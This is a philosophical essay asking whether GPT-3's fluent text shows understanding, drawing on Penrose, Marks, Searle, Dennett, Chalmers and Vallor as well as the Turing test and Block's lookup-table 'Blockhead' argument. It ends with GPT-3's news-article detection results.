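# Does Fluent Text Show Understanding? GPT-3, Pattern Matching and the Claim That Minds Are Not Computable

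## GPT-3 and the two grounds for denying that it understands

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. It is a language model, a program trained on text to assign probabilities to what comes next, and it uses those probabilities to write. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that readers had difficulty telling its news articles from those written by people. GPT-3's fluency revived an older dispute about whether a computer can understand the text it produces.

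People who deny that GPT-3 understands do so on two grounds, and often on both at once. The first is the pattern-matching thesis, that the model produces text from statistical regularities in its training text, without any grasp of what the words mean. The second is the non-computability thesis, that the human mind has some power that no computation could reproduce. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the engineer Robert J. Marks have each defended a version of the non-computability thesis, and Penrose and Marks count understanding among the powers that no computer can have.

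### How GPT-3 writes

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given up to 2,048 tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The table shows three rounds of this loop, starting from "She bit into the lemon and". The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

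| Text so far | Some candidates, with invented probabilities | Token picked |
|---|---|---|
| She bit into the lemon and | winced 0.31, made 0.22, smiled 0.03 | made |
| She bit into the lemon and made | a 0.64, her 0.09, lemonade 0.02 | a |
| She bit into the lemon and made a | face 0.81, sound 0.04, cake 0.01 | face |

The software can either always pick the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Here it drew "made", although "winced" was more likely. The probability of continuing with "made a face" is the product of the probabilities at each step, 0.22 × 0.64 × 0.81, or about 0.11, so this would happen in roughly one run in nine.

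The probabilities depend on 175 billion parameters, which are adjustable numbers arranged in 96 layers of calculation. In training, the program runs the model on real text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.22 gives a penalty of about 1.51, and a probability of 0.81 gives only 0.21. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. GPT-3 was trained only on text, so its inputs never included a lemon or a picture of one.

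GPT-3's parameters stay fixed after training, but a user can give it a new task by putting a few examples in the input text, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence to translate. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. They chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training, a question close to the one in the pattern-matching dispute.

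Later models keep the loop, but developers also train them on human feedback. People compare answers, and the training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They can call tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and many take images as input as well as text. An objection based on GPT-3 having had only text therefore does not apply to them unchanged.

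### A podcast of 2023 and two reactions from 2020

In Mind Matters' hour-long podcast episode *Is the Human Brain Just GPT-3 Made of Meat?* (2023), Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, talked with Pat Flynn, host of the podcast *Philosophy for the People*, about the benefits and limits of GPT-3, the mind-body problem and the "non-computable" qualities of human persons. The title reverses the usual comparison. If the brain is just GPT-3 made of meat, human understanding is itself a kind of text prediction, and the contrast between a person who understands and a program that matches patterns loses its force.

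In a lecture summary, Marks (2026) held that AI has no emotions, creativity or understanding and never will. He compared this limit with the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge, which nobody expects better compasses to overcome. He acknowledged Penrose as a great influence. Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* (2025), a further episode with Flynn and Eric Holloway, called computationalism, the view that the human mind is fundamentally a computer, mathematically impossible.

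Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which Marks directs at the Discovery Institute in Seattle. The center's *About the Center* page gives its mission as exploring AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI*, an earlier briefing paper from the center (2018), committed it to the view that humans will forever remain exceptional in the face of machines. The publisher thus starts from the conclusion that Marks argues for, although this has no bearing on whether his premises are true.

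Others denied that GPT-3 thinks before Marks did, and one can deny it without sharing his view of human beings. Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, called the model a "language smoke machine" in September 2020. In *AI called GPT-3 can write like a human*, he described it as a fallacy to assume that language must come from a mind, as smoke must come from fire, because the reader's brain supplies the coherence. Some of his reasons were specific to GPT-3, which had no experience of the world and produced absurdities, such as a warning that cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice could kill. But he also dismissed the model as "just an algorithm", cited the philosopher John Searle's view that only machines with causal powers equivalent to a brain's could think, and extended his verdict to an imaginary "GPT-9000". That wider verdict needs an argument about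 programs in general, because a later model might not make the grape juice mistake.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, was more open. His essay appeared the same year in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. He agreed that the training is mindless analysis of the statistics of language, but thought that doing this really well takes some capacities of general intelligence, and he saw glimmers of them in GPT-3. He did not rule out consciousness, since he was already open to the idea that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious. He regarded understanding as the big question, because GPT-3 never connects its words to perception and action. He suspected that such models would force philosophers to take apart the concept of understanding and rebuild it. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, raised a related difficulty in the same collection.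 She had given GPT-3 a task in a language she had invented, and it found the rule. She had come to doubt that it is easy to tell whether GPT-3 had generalised or merely combined things it had seen before.

### Why the two denials are independent

The pattern-matching thesis is about particular systems, so the result of testing it may differ from one model to the next. Researchers can test it by giving a model problems unlike anything in its training text or by examining the calculations inside it. These tests depend on an account of what grasping a meaning involves, and part of the disagreement is about that account, but evidence about the system still counts for or against the thesis.

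The non-computability thesis covers every computer, including those nobody has built. Penrose stated it in these general terms when he told Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man* that training neural networks for longer would never yield anything like human understanding. Inspecting individual networks cannot establish such a general claim, so its defenders have to show by argument that the mind has a power no computation could reproduce. To conclude that GPT-3 does not understand, they must add that understanding is this power or depends on it.

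Either thesis can be true while the other is false. GPT-3 might only match patterns while a different program, such as a detailed simulation of a human brain, did understand. Conversely, a model might build an accurate internal representation of the things it writes about and reason from it, which would make the pattern-matching thesis false of that model, and still lack a power that no computation can supply. Evidence that a model does more than match patterns therefore does not refute the non-computability thesis, and refuting Penrose would not show that GPT-3 understands what it writes.

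### Algorithms, Turing machines and what is computable

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that someone can follow without judgement, such as the school method for long multiplication. Alan Turing made the idea precise in 1936. De Mol (2025) explains in *Turing Machines* that Turing's machines are simple abstract devices for investigating the extent and limits of what can be computed. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the machine's present state and the symbol under the head.

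A machine that checks whether a row has an even number of strokes needs only two working states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even". At each stroke it switches state and moves one square to the right. At the first blank square it writes the name of its current state and stops.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine can output the correct answer for every input. The standard example of a problem that is not computable is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H solved it, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if H outputs "stops" and stop if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, whatever H outputs about D is false, so H cannot exist.

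This result alone does not show that people can do anything Turing machines cannot, because nobody has a method that settles the halting problem for every program either. A defender of non-computable minds still has to identify such an ability. Lucas and Penrose look for one in Gödel's theorem.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, connects the formal definition with the everyday idea. In a common formulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning any that someone could do by following exact rules mechanically. The thesis doesn't cover whether everything a brain does is work of that kind, so Penrose can accept it in full and still deny that minds are computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the thesis is often misunderstood in recent writing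 on the philosophy of mind.

GPT-3 is an algorithm by this definition. It makes each prediction through a long but finite series of arithmetic operations on stored numbers, which a person with enough paper and time could do by hand. The same is true of its successors, however their developers trained them, so if no algorithm can understand, none of these models understands.

### Penrose's four positions and Chalmers's three questions

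In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose sorted views of mind and computation into four positions. They concern conscious awareness, but he thinks understanding requires consciousness, so they are relevant to understanding too.

- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to evoke awareness.
- B: The brain's physical action evokes awareness. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not be aware.
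- C: The brain's physical action evokes awareness, and no computer could even simulate that action properly.
- D: No scientific account, physical or computational, can explain awareness.

Penrose holds C. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) objected that Penrose's list combines separate issues, since A, B and C are about what produces awareness and D is about what would explain it. One can accept both A and D, as Chalmers does. He proposed asking separately what it takes to simulate our physical action, to evoke conscious awareness, and to explain it. One can answer each question that computation is enough (C), that physics is enough but only with features beyond computation (P), or that not even physics is enough (N), which gives 27 combinations. These letters are separate from Penrose's labels. His A becomes C on simulating and C on evoking, his B becomes C and P, his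 C becomes P and P, and his D is N on explaining.

| | Simulate | Evoke | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett, a functionalist | C | C | C |
| Chalmers | C | C | N |
| Searle | C | P | P |
| Penrose | P | P | P |
| Marks (inferred) | N | N | N |

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist who thinks a computer could reproduce everything the brain does will give the same answer as Dennett. Chalmers wrote only that Searle "may be" in this row. Penrose's row reflects his belief that science can explain consciousness once it has better tools, which is how the Gifford Archives summarise the aim of his book.

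Chalmers did not place Marks, so his row is an inference from an interview in Mind Matters (2022). In it, Marks said he believes in something "external to the brain" and rejected the assumption that science can explain everything. These statements suggest N on evoking and explaining. His answer on simulating is harder to infer. He granted that computers "can simulate a lot" but denied that they will ever be creative or write an AI better than themselves, and those are claims about what machines will do as well as what they will feel. If something outside the brain makes that difference to what people do, N is also the right answer on simulating.

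Marks cites Penrose as an ally, and they agree that computation is not enough, but they disagree about what is missing. Marks argued in the interview that a materialist, who thinks natural law describes everything, must conclude that people are computers made of meat. Penrose's position is a counterexample, since he looks for the non-computable ingredient in physics.

The rows also have different implications for machines. If Searle is right, a computer could match everything a person writes and understand none of it, so its writing could never settle whether it understands. Penrose, by contrast, holds that some human performance is beyond any computer, so a machine that matched it would count against him. The pattern-matching thesis has no row of its own. A functionalist who answers C to all three questions can still hold that GPT-3 runs the wrong computation.

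## What understanding and intentionality mean

People who disagree about whether GPT-3 understands often mean different things by the word. Some mean that a system can answer and act correctly in new cases. Others mean that it has an internal model of its subject, that its states are about things in the world, or that it is aware of what it grasps. In *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, an essay about GPT-3, Shannon Vallor described understanding as a lifelong labour that people share. A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another.

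### Abilities and internal models

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated understanding as part of knowing how to do things. On a view like his, a child understands long division if she can work out new sums, notice her mistakes and explain the steps, whether or not anything further happens in her mind.

To qualify as understanding language, a model would have to correctly answer a wide enough range of questions that differ from anything in its training text. This is a matter of degree. In the collection edited by Zimmermann and colleagues, Askell reported that GPT-3 achieved the best results to date on a trivia test after seeing one example, but struggled to tell whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. She added that such a failure is hard to interpret, because the model might be able to do the task but fail to identify it from a short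 prompt.

Vallor objected that people who define understanding as competence at solving problems mistake the effect for the cause. One possible cause of this competence is an internal model. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people and animals carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them.

Two programs that answer questions about a family show the difference this makes. One stores a list of questions with their answers, such as "Who is Cara's grandmother?" and "Ann". The other stores only each person's parents and works out grandmothers, cousins and aunts from them. Both may answer every question on the list correctly. But when a baby is born, the second program needs only the parents' names to answer every question about how the baby is related to the others.

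To establish that a language model qualifies in this sense, researchers would have to find something inside it that corresponds to the arrangement of what it is writing about, and show that changing this changes the text to match. A reader who commented on the collection argued that GPT-3 already had rich internal representations. He wrote that the model builds dozens of representations of each word and its relationships to the rest of the text, and only then predicts the next word. He inferred much of this from the quality of GPT-3's output, which is weaker evidence than examining the model itself. Even if he was right, representing how words relate in a document may not amount to modeling the things the document describes.

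### Vallor's labour of understanding

Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks GPT-3 lacks understanding as well as feeling, self-awareness and free will. She says people understand by building and repairing connections between their ideas, so that a position holds up against their other beliefs, new experience and other people's questions. GPT-3, she argues, starts afresh with each task. Her main example is an essay that the philosopher Raphaël Millière had GPT-3 write on whether AI can be conscious. The essay reversed its position every few sentences, and Vallor concluded that GPT-3 had imitated essay writing without having a position to defend.

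On this view, to understand, a language model would need a history that constrains what it writes next, and a place among others who question its answers and build on them. In her shorter piece for Zimmermann and colleagues, Vallor allowed that something other than an animal mechanism could in principle perform the labour of understanding, but denied that GPT-3 or a more powerful version of it could. In *Understanding is not an act but a Labor* (downes.ca, 2023), Stephen Downes, a specialist in online learning, replied that such labour is not in principle beyond an AI, and noted that GPT-3 lacks memory "out of the box". The two agree about the principle but differ over how far a language model is from meeting the condition. Many chatbots now keep notes from earlier conversations, which supplies at least some of the missing history.

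Vallor also claimed that the labour affects performance. Without it, she wrote, intelligence fails in just the ways GPT-3 fails, such as by contradicting itself or muddling causes and effects in a story about a broken window. If a later model stopped making these mistakes, either it would be doing the labour or the labour would not be needed to avoid them. Vallor seems to have expected the latter, since she predicted that "more stable, adaptable and robust forms of unthinking intelligence" would replace GPT-3's unreliable performance. But if machines can become reliable without understanding, GPT-3's mistakes are poor evidence that it did not understand. Her case that a reliable model lacks understanding would have to rest on its lack of a history and of a shared life with others.

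### What it is for a state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and has no special connection with intending to do things. A belief that Paris is large is about Paris, and so is a wish to go there. The philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), where he proposed that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomena do. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist, as when a child hopes for a visit from Father Christmas, but an ordinary physical relation, such as kicking a ball, requires its object to exist.

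A map of Paris, however, is a physical object that is about Paris. Searle explained such cases by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. The map's intentionality is derived because the map is about Paris only because people made it and read it that way. A person's belief about Paris has original intentionality because it is about Paris whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle distinguished both from figures of speech such as "the lawn is thirsty", which attribute intentionality to something that has none.

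By this account, GPT-3's sentences about lemons are about lemons only because English speakers read them that way. For the model itself to understand, it would need states with original intentionality. Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program is never enough to produce such states. Others set a condition that a machine could more easily meet, such as perceiving things and acting on them. Chalmers's doubts about GPT-3 were based on a condition of this kind.

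Dennett denied that human intentionality is original in Searle's sense. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagined a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where people use it with local coins of the same size and weight. When a Panamanian coin goes in, whether the machine has correctly detected it or mistaken it for a quarter depends on what people are using the machine for, not on anything inside it. Dennett then imagined someone who builds a robot to protect their hibernating body for centuries. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, but Searle would have to say that its states are about things only because of its builder's purposes. Dennett argued that people are in the same position, because natural selection built them to preserve their genes.

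A defender of Searle can reply that natural selection has no purposes from which thoughts could get their meaning. Nobody designed human brains, so if thoughts are about anything, it must be because of what brains do. Dennett agreed that nobody designed brains, but thought that selection for what works can produce intentionality gradually, without an original source. On either view, if natural selection, which understands nothing, can produce states that are about things, then the fact that an automatic training procedure produced a language model's states does not by itself show that they are about nothing.

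Dennett's account starts from the intentional stance, his term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, ignores its circuits and assumes that it wants to win and will notice a threat to its queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it really believes anything.

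GPT-3 did badly by this standard. Askell found that if a prompt introduced the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 called itself Sarah and spoke well of science. If the prompt introduced Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it called itself Bob and spoke badly of it. One could predict the text from the character in the prompt, but not from what GPT-3 itself believed about science.

People may still feel drawn to the intentional stance. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, used GPT-3 to simulate an interview with the late novelist Terry Pratchett, and the text turned into a plea for help. In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Shevlin wrote that he felt some obligation to offer comfort, although he knew he was not talking to a mind. For Dennett, that feeling is not enough to make GPT-3 a believer, because predictions made by treating it as one must also keep coming true.

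### Penrose's chain from intelligence to awareness

Penrose uses "understanding" in a sense that involves being aware of what one grasps. The editor's introduction to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* by Penrose, Severino and colleagues (2022) summarises a talk in Milan in which he preferred tracing the connections between words to defining them. He proposed two connections:

1. Intelligence requires understanding.
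2. Understanding requires awareness.

It follows that nothing without awareness is intelligent, so a language model would have to be conscious to be intelligent. Penrose thinks that no computation, however complicated, produces consciousness.

If Penrose is right about consciousness, the chain shows that computation cannot produce understanding or intelligence either. But his main argument starts from understanding. In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) acknowledged that he had been able to argue for a non-computable ingredient only in understanding, though he believed other aspects of consciousness need one too. The chain cannot establish that further belief, because understanding might require awareness and something else, and the non-computable part might be the something else.

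Penrose's first link, between intelligence and understanding, rests on how people normally use the two words, but usage varies. In a summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) himself allowed that chess computers show what one can think of as intelligent behaviour, though they rely more on calculation than people do. Chalmers was inclined to grant GPT-3 a weak form of intelligence, at least as measured by behaviour, but left open whether it understood. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean success at hard problems can reject the link without disagreeing with Penrose about what any machine can do.

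Penrose thinks that understanding affects what a system can do. He cited chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood, some designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. The results separated people from computers almost completely. This is good evidence that the programs of the time solved problems differently from people, but it doesn't show that awareness caused the difference.

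The link between understanding and awareness has to allow for sudden insights. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled stepping onto an omnibus and suddenly seeing a connection between non-Euclidean geometry and a class of functions he had been studying. He had not been thinking about the problem, but he felt certain at once and checked the result later. Penrose granted that the unconscious mind seems to produce such ideas, but he thought awareness was necessary for judging their worth, which often means surveying a whole topic in an instant.

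Baars (1995), in *Can Physics Provide a Theory of Consciousness?*, objected that Penrose has no role for unconscious processing and appears to deny that it exists. This goes too far, given what Penrose wrote about inspiration and his concession, quoted by Doyle (1990) in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, that much mental activity might work like a computer. But Baars's examples still challenge Penrose's link between understanding and awareness. People follow rules of syntax without being aware of them, and someone who had orange juice for breakfast today may switch to milk tomorrow without thinking of the juice. If Poincaré's unconscious mind picked out one good idea from many useless ones, it did some of the judging before he was aware of the result.

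A mathematician in a dreamless sleep still understands calculus, so understanding cannot require awareness at every moment. It is more plausible that people understand a proof only if they can consciously see why it works. This allows for unconscious insight while still ruling out understanding in a system that is never aware of anything. But Penrose has to show that conscious judgement achieves something an unconscious check could not, and his argument for this relies on Gödel's theorem. Critics had attacked his arguments heavily, so *The essential role of consciousness in mathematical cognition* (2010) offers others for similar conclusions.

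Awareness without understanding is much easier to find. A traveller can hear every word of an announcement in a language she doesn't know. Penrose does not claim that awareness is enough for understanding, and he attributes consciousness to dogs and mice, which do not follow proofs. Showing that a language model was conscious would therefore not show that it understood its own text.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, largely accepted Penrose's description of awareness and understanding, but thought that a program could have both. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), he sketched a robot that stores its beliefs as sentences of mathematical logic. One part of its memory is its "consciousness", and the robot can reason only with the sentences in that part. Sentences about its surroundings appear there automatically, for example when someone comes into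 the room. The robot is aware of itself when it observes its own memory and forms sentences about that memory, such as one stating that it does not know a certain telephone number.

Penrose replied that mental words are easy to define in computational terms, but he was not convinced that such definitions captured the qualities people actually have. McCarthy's sketch describes a useful ability, since a robot that can tell what it doesn't know can go and find out, but the sketch doesn't explain why having sentences in one part of a memory should feel like anything.

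### Four hard cases

In *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, Marks (2022) compared computers to Kevin Brooks, a law student in John Jay Osborn's novel *The Paper Chase*. Brooks can recite a complicated case word for word after one reading, but he lacks the analytic skill to use what he has memorised, and he flounders in his course. Computers can store vast numbers of facts, Marks wrote, but intelligence also takes understanding.

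Brooks is conscious, and his thoughts about contracts really are about contracts. If humans have a non-computable power, he presumably has it too. But he cannot apply his knowledge, so the example fits the view of understanding as an ability. On that view, a computer that analysed unfamiliar cases well would understand the law better than Brooks. The comparison can therefore count against a program that only stores and retrieves information, but not against computers in general.

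The table adds a thermostat, a pocket calculator and a child who recites a Latin prayer without knowing the language, and includes GPT-3 for comparison. The verdicts on Brooks are about the law, and those on the child are about the words of the prayer.

| | Ability in new cases | Internal model | States about the subject | Awareness of what it grasps | Shared labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
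| Thermostat | At one task | Barely | Searle no, Dennett barely | No | No |
| Calculator | Yes, at sums | Yes, of arithmetic | Searle no, Dennett barely | No | No |
| Child | No | No | Hardly | No | Partly |
| GPT-3 | Partly | Disputed | Searle no, Dennett weakly | Disputed | No |

The calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, and its steps follow the structure of arithmetic. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability can still deny that the calculator understands addition by requiring a wider range of abilities. A person who understands addition also knows when to add, and wouldn't add two temperatures to find out how warm a room is. Penrose would not accept any range of abilities as sufficient for understanding. In an interview with the University of Oxford, he said that a computer may produce an answer without "the faintest idea what it's doing".

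Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has a very minimal kind of belief about the temperature. Little ties its state to temperature in particular, since much the same device, connected differently, could keep a water tank full. As a system gains more ways to detect and affect its surroundings, fewer interpretations of its states fit its behavior, and Dennett thought we can then say more definitely what it believes.

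The child cannot answer a question about the prayer or change a word of it, so she does worse than the calculator on the test of ability. She is aware of the sounds but not of their meaning. Yet she is joining a practice with people who can teach her what the words mean, which matters on Vallor's view. Vallor contrasted a songbird that mimics a lullaby with a new father who sings a tuneless variation on the one his mother sang to him. Only the father knows what a lullaby is for, though the bird may produce the better tune.

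### How much of the dispute is verbal

In a 2011 paper, Chalmers proposed a test for verbal disputes in which the people involved stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "understands", Vallor and a researcher who defines it as competence could agree on what GPT-3 wrote, which tasks it failed and how little it carried over from one task to the next. Much of their disagreement would disappear. They could still disagree about whether a system can become reliably competent without a shared history, but that is a question about causes, which evidence can help answer.

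Other disagreements remain when both sides use "understanding" in the same sense. Two people who agree that understanding is the ability to deal with new cases may disagree about whether a model's answer to a new question shows that ability or draws on similar text from its training. Searle and Dennett could agree about everything a machine does and how it works, and still disagree about whether its states are about anything in their own right.

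Penrose and McCarthy could state their disagreement without the word "awareness". Penrose can grant that McCarthy's robot would be aware in the sense of having sentences about itself available for reasoning. They still disagree about whether any program could have conscious experience, and about whether a system without it could do everything that a person who understands can do.

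## Whether fluent text is evidence of understanding

Someone who reads a clear and relevant essay usually concludes that its writer understood the subject. This doesn't follow by logic alone, because the writer may have copied the essay or learned it by heart. It is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from a rash to measles. Applied to a language model, the argument runs:

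1. The model writes fluent, relevant text on a wide range of subjects.
2. If it understood what it was writing, one would expect it to write such text.
3. No other explanation accounts for the text as well.
4. So the model probably understands what it writes.

In Rapaport (2025), *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport treats the use of language as evidence that a system understands language, and this understanding as evidence that it thinks. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on step 3:

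odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the text given understanding ÷ probability of the text without it)

Suppose the odds that a system understands start out even, and a system that understands would write such a text nine times in ten. If a system without understanding would write it only once in a thousand attempts, the odds rise to 900 to 1. If it would do so six times in ten, they rise only to 1.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same text is weaker evidence of understanding when a system without understanding is more likely to write it. Someone who holds, like Searle, that running a program is never enough for understanding would start the odds for a mere program at zero, and no evidence could raise them.

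### Descartes and Turing

René Descartes thought the rival explanation was hopeless. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he allowed that a machine might utter words, for example by crying out when someone touched it in a certain place. But he found it inconceivable that it could respond appropriately to whatever anyone said, as even the dullest people can. He argued that a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each thing it does, whereas reason works on every kind of occasion. No machine, he thought, could in practice have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

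Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models appear to challenge this claim. If the models do answer appropriately, Descartes was wrong about what machines can say, but it's unclear which part of his reasoning failed. Perhaps a machine can have something like reason, or perhaps conversation requires less reason than he supposed.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, now called the Turing test. He argued that answering the original question from the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent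 chance of being right after five minutes. He treated success as a sufficient but not a necessary sign of thinking, since a machine might think and still be bad at imitating people.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* also replies to the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that we can't check whether other people feel anything either, yet we accept that they do. He imagined an interrogator asking the author of a sonnet why its first line compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day. If a machine kept giving sensible answers to such questions, he thought, Jefferson would not dismiss it as a contrivance. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved before we could answer whether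 machines can think.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that Turing simply asserted that a machine thinks if it can convince people it does. Some of his defenders reply that the test asks us to judge a machine as we already judge each other. But conversation isn't our only evidence about other people. They have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did, so it would be surprising if they spoke as we do without understanding. We don't have this evidence for a machine with a different construction and history, so we have to rely more on its conversation.

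### ELIZA and Blockhead

One rival explanation is that the reader supplies the meaning. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. According to the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), ELIZA searched the user's sentence for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked, with "father" above "everybody". If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It also changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" so that it could return a remark as a question, and it stored some earlier sentences to use when it found no key word. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

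People who set out to test ELIZA were rarely fooled for long, and a better judge would not be fooled. Block therefore imagined a machine that no judge could catch out, because it gives a sensible reply to anything anyone could say. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

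Block wrote that this machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is not evidence of his own ability once we know how he does it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

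McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputed Block's verdict on the machine. Suppose researchers wrote a program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, and we were willing to credit it with mental states. In principle, automatic rules like those used to speed up software could turn this program into a table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argued that the table would then deserve whatever mental states we had granted to the original program. A defender of Block can answer that any thinking took place while the replies were being worked out, and that the table only stores the results. But that defence again relies on how the replies were produced, not on how simple it is to look them up. The dispute doesn't undermine Block's main conclusion, because both sides need to know more than what the machine types.

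### How large the table would have to be

A more economical version of Blockhead stores one reply for each series of remarks the interrogator might make. Block considered an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. If the interrogator can choose among 10¹⁵ remarks at every turn, there are 10¹⁵ possible series after one remark, 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ after two, and so on. The table shows how many replies the machine would need for the last turn alone, with rough figures for comparison.

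| Remarks by the interrogator | Stored replies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 100 million gigabytes, at 100 bytes a reply |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | A million billion times as much |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms |

So a lookup table for a chat of six short remarks would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. McDermott allowed the interrogator up to 85 words at a time, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000, and calculated more than 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn.

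Block knew of this difficulty and answered that his machine had only to be logically possible. That is enough for his purpose, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. But someone who wants to know whether an actual machine understands can ignore explanations that would require a machine larger than the universe.

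Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, made this into an argument for the Turing test. He started from an estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information and raised it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Each character of English carries about one bit, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with each character. That number passes 10²⁰⁰ after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Any machine that can reliably converse for longer than that must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

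A judge sees only a sample of what a machine can do, but Shieber showed in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that the sample need not be large. Suppose a machine replies sensibly to fewer than half of all possible series of remarks. The probability that it would do so for more than three-quarters of 1,000 series chosen at random is about 1 in 10²⁷. Real judges, however, don't choose their remarks at random. They ask common questions, such as where someone lives or what that person did at the weekend, and a machine could answer these well while failing on most others. Shieber also said that he had answered only Block's objection, and that some other argument against the test might succeed.

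A similar calculation shows that GPT-3 can't be a literal table of replies. Its 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. On the figures above, a table of replies to single 20-word remarks would need nearly 300,000 times as much space. But a program could also be something between a complete table and a mind. Block suggested a hybrid that combined a smaller store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott replied that nobody had a realistic plan for shrinking the table that much without doing serious AI research on how language and knowledge work. If he was right, the more a program compresses, the less it resembles Blockhead, though that alone doesn't show that it understands.

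### How people tested GPT-3

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, they tested whether readers could recognise its news articles. They gave the model the headline and subtitle of a real article, with three earlier articles as examples, and had it write about 200 words. Around 80 people in the United States judged whether a person or a machine had written each text. They were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50. They were right 86 per cent of the time about articles from a much smaller model that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The result for GPT-3 was almost the same with articles of about 500 words. Only 12 per cent of the judgements were correct for one GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church.

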